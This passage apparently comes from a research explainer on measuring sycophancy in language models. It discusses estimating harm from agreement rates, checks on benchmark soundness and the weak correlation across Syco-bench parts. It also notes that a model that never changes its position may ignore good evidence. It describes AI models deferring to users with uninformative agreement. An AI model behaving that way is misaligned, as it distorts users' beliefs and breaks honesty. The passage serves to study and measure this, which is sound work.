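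Agreement rates also help estimate harm. In the invented example, harm per chat was the frequency of uninformative agreement multiplied by the average squared shift in belief. Measuring the shift requires human participants, but benchmarks can estimate the frequency. The most suitable benchmarks give a model both sides of the same question.

Researchers comparing models need to know that the test is sound. Gupta and colleagues recommend checking whether objections name an answer and where the formatting instructions appear, and reporting changes towards the truth separately from changes away from it. A single rate is also too narrow. *PARROT* notes that a model's score on one part of the benchmark Syco-bench was only weakly related to its scores on the other parts (correlations below 0.3). The lowest score is not always the best, either. Botas and colleagues point out that a model that never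 changed its position would appear free of deference but might ignore good evidence.

Researchers could run benchmarks on every model, then run user studies on a few models with very different agreement rates and calculate the harm to users' beliefs. If the rates predicted the harm well, companies could rely on the cheaper benchmarks between user studies. The results from Naveed and Fain suggest that companies should first check whether the rates predict the harm.
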